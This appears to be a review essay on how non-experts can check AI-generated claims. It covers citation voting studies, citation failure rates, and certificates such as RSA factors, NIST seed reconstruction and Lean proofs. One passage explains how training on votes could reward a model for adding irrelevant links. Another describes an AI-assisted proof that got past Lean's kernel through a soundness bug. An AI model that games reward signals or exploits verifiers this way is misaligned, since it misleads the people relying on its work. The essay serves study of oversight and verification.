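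Newer experiments have not identified one best way to make people think critically about an AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's writing plan and draft contained errors. A design called "Assumptions" led to more accurate judgements than one called "WhatIf", but the effect was small, and few other differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

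Asking raters for their own answers before they see AI advice may be most useful as a record of what they didn't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people said they didn't know in 35% of cases without AI advice and 1% with it. When people with AI advice also had a financial stake in being right, the figure rose to 7%. Similar advice could make a group of raters look far more certain than they are, even when the AI is wrong.

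Raters given a verdict must also guess how much weight it deserves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied verbal AI recommendations about whether someone in an image was over or under 21. An ideal user would treat such advice as a signal with a known likelihood ratio, but the paper concludes that people may not.

Companies can avoid these problems by never showing the verdict to the rater and combining the two judgements afterwards. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a second person settles disagreements. In data on more than 50,000 human choices, it also did better than AI advice with explanations, except when people's own accuracy was no better than chance. This exception matters for technical claims because a rater who cannot check a claim may have little to contribute independently.

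### From general facts to technical claims

Most of these experiments used facts that an ordinary reader can understand once given the right passage. For example, anyone can compare a claim about Joe Torre's ranking with a sentence that states the ranking. But an accurate quotation about how an AI agent chose its statistical test might be useless to a rater who does not know which test was appropriate.

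The two-answer study included 12 graduate-level science questions, on which people scored 36% without help and 44% with the model's two answers. Twelve questions are too few to support a conclusion, and the participants saw suggested answers instead of quoted evidence. None of these experiments directly tests whether quotations help non-experts judge technical research.

The choice of items also limits the results. Jain and colleagues used sentences on which their AI had low confidence, and Si and colleagues used claims written to deceive. Raters might react differently to a stream of mostly correct claims, because they could get used to agreeing. A research claim can also be partly right, for example when a training method works but the agent exaggerates the benefit, but the Google DeepMind experiment reduced all ratings to accurate or inaccurate. It also counted "can't confidently assess"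 as a mistake, although that would be the most useful answer for a claim nobody could check.

An AI may find sound passages and then misread them, so a careful rater can have everything needed to reach the right answer even when the AI's verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they divided their results by whether the final verdict was correct, without checking the individual quotations. Some of the quotations shown with wrong verdicts may therefore have been sound, which could explain why quoted evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong. They had also trained the AI to look for evidence both for and against each claim. Raters might do much worse with quotations from an AI that had learned to select only the passages most likely to win their agreement.

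## Citations in public votes on AI answers

On public voting sites, visitors ask their own questions. Two unnamed AI models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the answer they think is better. Developers use these votes to rank models and can also train models on them. The votes show which citations people prefer, but they don't measure whether those citations help people judge answers correctly.

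### Supporting and irrelevant citations in Search Arena

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web before answering. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 people from 136 countries took part in 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. They could click on the citations in each answer. Arena (2026), which runs the voting site, had counted 183,043 votes by late January 2026.

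To see whether voters cared if a citation supported its claim, the researchers sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, such as looking up a fact or asking for a recommendation. About 780 conversations remained after they dropped those with pages they couldn't download. A language model split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. It then read the page and labelled it as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels.

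The researchers counted each kind of citation in both answers and added the differences to a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. In simplified form:

log-odds that answer A wins = strength of model A − strength of model B + coefficient × (A's lead in citations)

The model strengths account for some models writing better answers in general. A positive coefficient means that, between equally strong models, the answer with more citations tends to win. With a coefficient of 0.29, a lead of one unit on the researchers' normalised scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

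Voters favoured supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but the sample of 780 conversations may contain too few of them for a precise estimate.

Some of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot. The researchers read examples and found loosely related pages and claims that differed subtly from the source. A voter who opened such a page would see the right topic and could easily miss that the page didn't support the claim.

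Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, and voters liked longer answers (coefficient 0.334). But length probably doesn't explain the whole preference for answers with more citations. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena included length and the number of citations in the same regression and found that both still mattered.

Voters also responded to content. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) broke answers from about 7,000 Search Arena contests into single facts and scored each answer by how many important ones it contained. Higher-scoring answers tended to win.

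### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

Researchers seem to react differently to bad citations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models in a contest received the same extracts from papers, and the site removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points.

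| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources:

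diversity = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log₂ p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0, and an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3.

Their regression predicts the vote from differences between the two answers in the diversity, number and age of their citations, their length, and how much content each has that the other lacks. Each estimate shows how the predicted vote changes when one of these differences changes and the others stay the same. The regression is a "mixed-effects" model, so it also allows for some AI models winning more often and for citations mattering more in some subjects than in others. Otherwise, the estimates could overstate the effect of citations if better models happen to cite more.

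When an answer's lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in citation count lowered that chance by about 3.5 points. The effect of diversity could be close to zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 3.51 points. The effect of citation count is more clearly different from zero, with an interval from −5.3 to −1.8 points.

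The negative effect of citation count does not necessarily mean that researchers dislike answers with many sources. With diversity held constant, extra citations are often repeats, which may clutter the text. For example, an answer that cites eight papers twice each has the same diversity as one that cites them once each, but twice as many citations. Citing a new paper usually raises both count and diversity, so its net effect could be positive or negative.

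This distinction probably explains part of the apparent conflict with Search Arena, where the regression did not separate the number of citations from diversity. Zhao and colleagues did not separate them either, and found a slightly positive coefficient for number in SciArena. The two sites' results therefore differ most clearly on irrelevant citations, which were associated with winning in Search Arena and losing in SciArena.

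Hou and colleagues found effects in the same directions in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with answers compared by 31 PhD-level annotators. Greater citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while a higher number of citations lowered it by 6.5. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, which an annotator can notice without opening a source, lowered it by 10.1 points. But all the answers came from the same two models, and the regression did not control for one being better. If annotators preferred one model for other reasons, the estimated citation effects could reflect that preference.

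### Why the two groups might differ

Expertise is a plausible explanation, since a researcher who knows a field may recognise an irrelevant citation without opening the paper. But SciArena also differed from Search Arena in its questions, sources, formatting and training. Testing this explanation would require showing both groups of voters the same pairs of answers.

Both groups could open the sources, so access alone can't explain the difference. Researchers may have opened them more often than the public did, since most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one.

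Judges can prefer diverse citations without reading the sources. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same SciArena answers without access to the cited papers. All four favoured diverse citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.8 for the researchers who voted.

Length is at most a partial explanation. It had less influence on votes in SciArena than in Search Arena, and no reliable effect in Hou and colleagues' regression. In ResearchQA, annotators strongly preferred longer answers (21.4 points per standard deviation) but still marked down extra citations, so people who prefer long answers don't always prefer many citations.

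In Search Arena, the number of citations affected votes most on requests for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. Most SciArena questions asked for explanations of concepts, the state of a field or its open problems, which seem closer to analysis than to guidance. If question type were the main reason the two sets of results differ, the researchers voting in SciArena should have rewarded extra citations more than the public did in Search Arena.

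### How often citations fail

Rewarding citations would do less harm if nearly all of them supported their claims. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to programming. Ten search-using models from five companies answered every question in spring 2026. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 citations with the text they accompanied.

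The labels ran from full support, through a missing qualification and a distorted or reversed claim, to a page with only loosely related evidence or no support. The researchers counted the last two as failures, and 30.6% of citations failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model.

The exact rate is uncertain. It leaves out citations whose source said the opposite of the answer, so it understates unsupported claims overall. But for three of the companies, the researchers took two sentences around each citation mark, and one may not have been part of the cited claim, which could make the rate too high. The comparison covers only pages that the researchers could download. However, GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 citations.

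The presence of a citation is a weak cue to whether an answer is correct, because about 93% of the answers had at least one. If 60% of all answers were correct and every answer without a citation were wrong, an answer with a citation would still have only a 65% chance of being correct.

An answer with more citations is also more likely to contain a bad one. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed, but it gave nearly 13 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failed citation.

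Evaluators couldn't reliably tell from the type of source whether a citation supports its claim. Seo and colleagues also rated whether each source type suited the subject, so that a personal blog scored badly for a medical question. They found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations did, but 42.3% of its citations failed to support their claims. Claude Haiku 4.5's citations failed to support their claims least often, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable.

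An answer can be right even if its citations are bad. All ten models gave the same conclusion when asked about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations supported the text. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed to support the text. A voter who checked the citations could reasonably prefer the Anthropic models' answers, but would be mistaken to conclude the others were false.

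### What training on votes would reward

Nobody can calculate voters' accuracy or discrimination from these votes, because there is no right answer to score them against. Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as a preference, which seems sensible because many of the questions ask for advice or analysis. Their expert annotators agreed with the original voter in 68% of 100 sampled cases, excluding ties. In SciArena, a second researcher agreed with the first in 82% of cases. This agreement suggests that people were not voting at random, but the same misleading feature could have influenced them all.

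The regressions also cannot show that citations caused voters' choices. A model that finds more useful material may write a better answer and cite more pages, and voters may care only about the answer. Experiments that add citations at random avoid this problem, but the one by Ding and colleagues gave only weak evidence that random citations raise trust. A voting site could test the effect by showing some visitors an answer with irrelevant links and others the same answer without them.

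Developers often use votes to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer and scores another model's answers during training. If irrelevant citations are correlated with winning answers, the reward model can learn to favour them even if voters never looked at them. The model being trained could then raise its score by adding links, which is easier than finding pages that support its claims.

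Votes from researchers are better training data, since answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations tended to lose. But a reward model that sees only the answer would struggle to learn this pattern, because it cannot check the cited pages. Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers to test their four language-model judges. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, lowered the preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Training with judges like these would reward references that look right much more than correct links.

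Developers can also train models directly on people's preferences about citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which should have a citation. People chose medical sentences most often, and chose sentences with numbers more often than any of the 11 language models tested did.

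Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half of these choices. Agreement with people on the remaining pairs rose by 9% to 12% for three of the models and fell slightly for the other two. Training on people's preferences can therefore change which sentences some models select for citation. But the choices covered only which sentences needed a source, so this training could not teach a model to pick a source that supports the sentence.

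## What outsiders could check in recent AI research results

Some research results come with a certificate, which is evidence that lets other people confirm the result with much less work than it took to find. This check works even if the AI that produced the certificate is careless or dishonest, whereas a rater who sees a p-value or a citation still depends on whoever chose it. Several AI results from the second half of 2026 came with certificates, while others rest on laboratory work or expert opinion. None of these cases tested raters, so they show which checks were possible but not how well non-experts would carry them out.

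### Multiplying two factors

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when you know only their product. The company behind RSA published a list of such products as challenges. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored a 260-digit number from the list. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor the 270-digit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number, its two factors and little else.

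Anyone can begin the check by hand. The factors end in 557,919 and 513,489. Multiplying these endings gives 286,485,269,391, so the full product must end in 269,391, as RSA-896 does. A forger could choose endings that match, so a careful rater would have a computer multiply the full numbers, which takes a fraction of a second. Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of 30 graphics processors running for a year), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

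The rater must also check that the product equals the official challenge number, because anyone can multiply two primes and claim to have factored the result.

Outsiders can check the factors by multiplying them, but they can't learn from this how Lu found them. His post went viral partly because it credited "good old pencil and paper". Hall (2026) set out to examine that boast in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* Lu had used an AI coding agent, which doesn't affect whether the factors are correct.

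Checking the multiplication also does not settle what the result means for security. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that ordinary computers still cannot break the 2048-bit version of RSA. Weis warned that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys. Both are expert estimates of how fast the computation needed grows with the size of the number, and the multiplication check does not help a rater judge them.

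### Recomputing the origin of a number

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve depends on a seed, a 20-byte number that a published procedure turns into part of the curve's definition. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves only it could break. The best available story, which Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

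Anthropic's team, working with Claude, found a mundane explanation for the official NIST elliptic curve seeds. Someone had fed the time, in seconds since the start of 1970, into an ordinary random number generator. They took its output 20 bytes at a time and tried each block as a seed until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda wrote a separate program that follows the same steps and got the official seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

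| Curve | Time fed to the generator | Date | Block that became the seed | Seed begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997 | 139th | 3045 |
| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997 | 1,136th | D09E |
| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997 | 1,842nd | C49D |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997 | 2,688th | A335 |
| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998 | 7,026th | BD71 |

Coincidence cannot explain these matches. There are about 10<sup>48</sup> possible 20-byte seeds, but trying 8,000 blocks for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 gives only about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> candidates. The chance of matching a particular official seed by luck is therefore about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>36</sup>.

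A non-expert could run Valsorda's program and compare its output with the published standard. They might not notice if a program just printed seeds stored in its code, so it helps that two parties wrote their own versions. Valsorda also had a reason to look for mistakes because he had offered a bounty for the answer, worth $36,864 once the winners chose to give it to charity.

It takes a further argument to conclude that the curves probably have no backdoor, which is what most people care about. In 2017 two cryptographers described a way to plant a weakness that needed about 2<sup>70</sup> possible seeds to choose from. An NSA employee who could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves would have had only about 2<sup>30</sup> options. Valsorda allowed for 16 curves because part of the procedure remains unexplained. His reconstruction produces 21 acceptable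 seeds, and only 10 of them match published curves. A rater can follow this arithmetic but has to rely on specialists for the 2<sup>70</sup> figure.

Recomputing the seeds also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic's title credits Claude, while Valsorda names ten people at Anthropic.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Most mathematical results have no certificate as short as two factors. But a person or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and Lean's kernel, a small program, can check every step. If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms and the definitions in the code. The rater does not need to understand the proof or trust its author.

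On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved how many operations a Fourier transform needs in a standard theoretical model. The transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the usual method has taken about N log N operations for N samples, and OpenAI proved that the minimum is close to N times the square root of log N. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof at home within a day, with the build taking about four hours on an Apple computer. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or added axioms, and Lean rejected a version of the statement that Ikesan had deliberately altered.

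A rater could understand that last test and ask for it. It shows that the checker would have detected a mismatch if the proof had belonged to a different statement. It can't show that the original statement describes the Fourier transform correctly. To check that, Maier read the short formal definitions and found that they match the paper.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the code exploited a missing check in the kernel. The code also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker someone else had written in another language, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

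Running several up-to-date checkers makes such an accident much less likely. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, and a single command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

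An evidence summary could list the checkers that accepted a proof, their versions and who ran them. This matters most for proofs that few people can run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. Anthropic asked a mathematician to look at it, but the first attempt to compile it ran out of memory. The mathematician succeeded only after borrowing a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

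### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because the type of number it uses includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody could easily disprove this version, without any mistake by the checker, and might then announce a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem "checked in Lean".

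A Lean expert would spot this error at once, but other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary, so the Lean code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Four days after the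 release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A rater could easily miss this gap, because catalogues reduce it to a label. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) puts a "Lean" badge beside each group of papers that has a formalisation, and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The badge is probably a valid cue, since none of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew after the release had Lean code. But a sign error was behind all three withdrawals, so they are little better evidence than a single case. A more useful badge would separate "main theorem checked" from "some supporting results checked", and show whether a person had compared the formal statement with the paper.

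Lean code can also leave out consequences of the theorem it proves. OpenAI's Fourier-transform paper includes a result about multiplying polynomials that its Lean code omits. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication derives in prose a limit on ordinary computer circuits, which specialists praised, but its Lean code doesn't include that step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the small independent site Go Check Yourself, reports that the site rebuilt the proof with two checkers and then formalised the missing step. The site also proved that circuits of the kind in question exist, because a theorem about objects that don't exist can be true but uninformative.

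OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the two proofs do not correspond. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is true even if the Lean proof differs from the written one. But a reader can't use the Lean proof as evidence that the written proof is sound. Raters therefore need to know whether they are judging the theorem or the written proof.

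The paper also proves that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, even with help on problems that computers are known to be unable to solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one theorem with one Lean statement.

The most common mismatch for non-experts is probably between a theorem and its popular summary. "The fast Fourier transform is not optimal" sounds like a promise of faster phones and medical scanners, but the theorem counts only weighted sums of two values. It ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice. For a signal of a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four or five, before counting constants that could eliminate it. A rater shown the claim "this will speed up medical scanners"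 beside the words "machine-checked proof" would have sound evidence for the theorem, but not for faster scanners.

### A biological discovery without a certificate

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. None of the announcement's several claims could be checked with a calculation as simple as multiplication.

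CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the CRISPR-like system did (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). An outsider with the DNA sequence could confirm that it appears in a database and resembles known CRISPR systems. But resemblance only suggests a function, and testing for that function takes laboratory experiments.

Novelty is harder to establish, because it means nobody else had found the system before. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. According to *The New York Times* in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations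 and that its biology team cannot read them. A rater can't find unpublished work by searching published papers, and can't inspect Anthropic's training data.

Mestre also thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. As with the elliptic-curve seeds, outsiders cannot establish by computation who did what. A complete log of people's instructions to the agents would help, but a rater would still have to trust that it was complete.

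### Research judged on quality

Many decisions about research concern its value, such as which of two proposed experiments is more promising or whether a criticism of a paper matters. No certificate exists for these judgements, and unlike forecasts of replication, they may never have an outcome to be scored against. Researchers usually compare them with expert opinion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to choose the proposal that experts had labelled as better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

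Tossing a coin for each pair would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model scored at the top of that range, and the best of several models has usually had some luck, so its score is weak evidence that it could judge proposals at all. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A verdict from such a model would be almost useless as a cue, however well the model argued for its choice.

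Human agreement with the expert labels is not high either, at about three-quarters, so some labels must be matters of taste or wrong. Conference reviewers also disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had experts rate individual criticisms instead of giving overall verdicts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, or about nine and a half minutes on each. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models from late 2025. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated how much the correct ones mattered.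 For those that mattered at least a little, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper (p = .009). The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

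Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The models may agree because an issue is real or because they share a blind spot, so a rater who saw several AI reviews might mistake a shared error for confirmation. The scientists identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Three of them caused most of the incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and files, and exaggerating small problems.

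One AI criticism of a paper on molecular simulation shows how hard such criticisms are for non-experts to judge. The AI objected that the paper's software passes numbers to a standard routine without checking for a condition that makes the routine fail, and it quoted the paper, the code and the routine's manual. A non-expert could confirm all three quotations, but would not know whether the condition ever arises in this kind of simulation, or whether chemists normally guard against it.

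In the same study, an AI judge accepted criticisms that sounded precise but that the experts had rejected. Non-experts might make the same mistake, but neither this study nor *TASTE* measured their accuracy, since the judges in both were experts or AI models.

### A video from the author

The theoretical computer science conference STOC requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee introduced the requirement because, as it explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

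A video of an author presenting a paper can show that the author can't say what the main theorem means, why earlier methods failed or which step of the proof is new. These are good reasons to look harder at the paper, because an author who doesn't understand a proof is unlikely to have caught its mistakes. But an AI-written proof can be correct even if the person presenting it doesn't understand it, and an author can fully understand what they meant to do and still present a false proof.

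Non-experts would probably learn less from the video than reviewers would. They might notice hesitation or an evasive answer, but an author might hesitate out of nerves even when the result is sound, or sound confident after rehearsing a script that an AI wrote. A clear explanation could also make non-experts too trusting, since the laypeople who read extracts from psychology papers were most over-optimistic about the claims they found clearest.

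It is harder to prepare for live questions than for a recording. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them. A non-expert could also ask useful questions, such as whether the Lean code proves the main theorem and who compared the Lean statement with the one in the paper.
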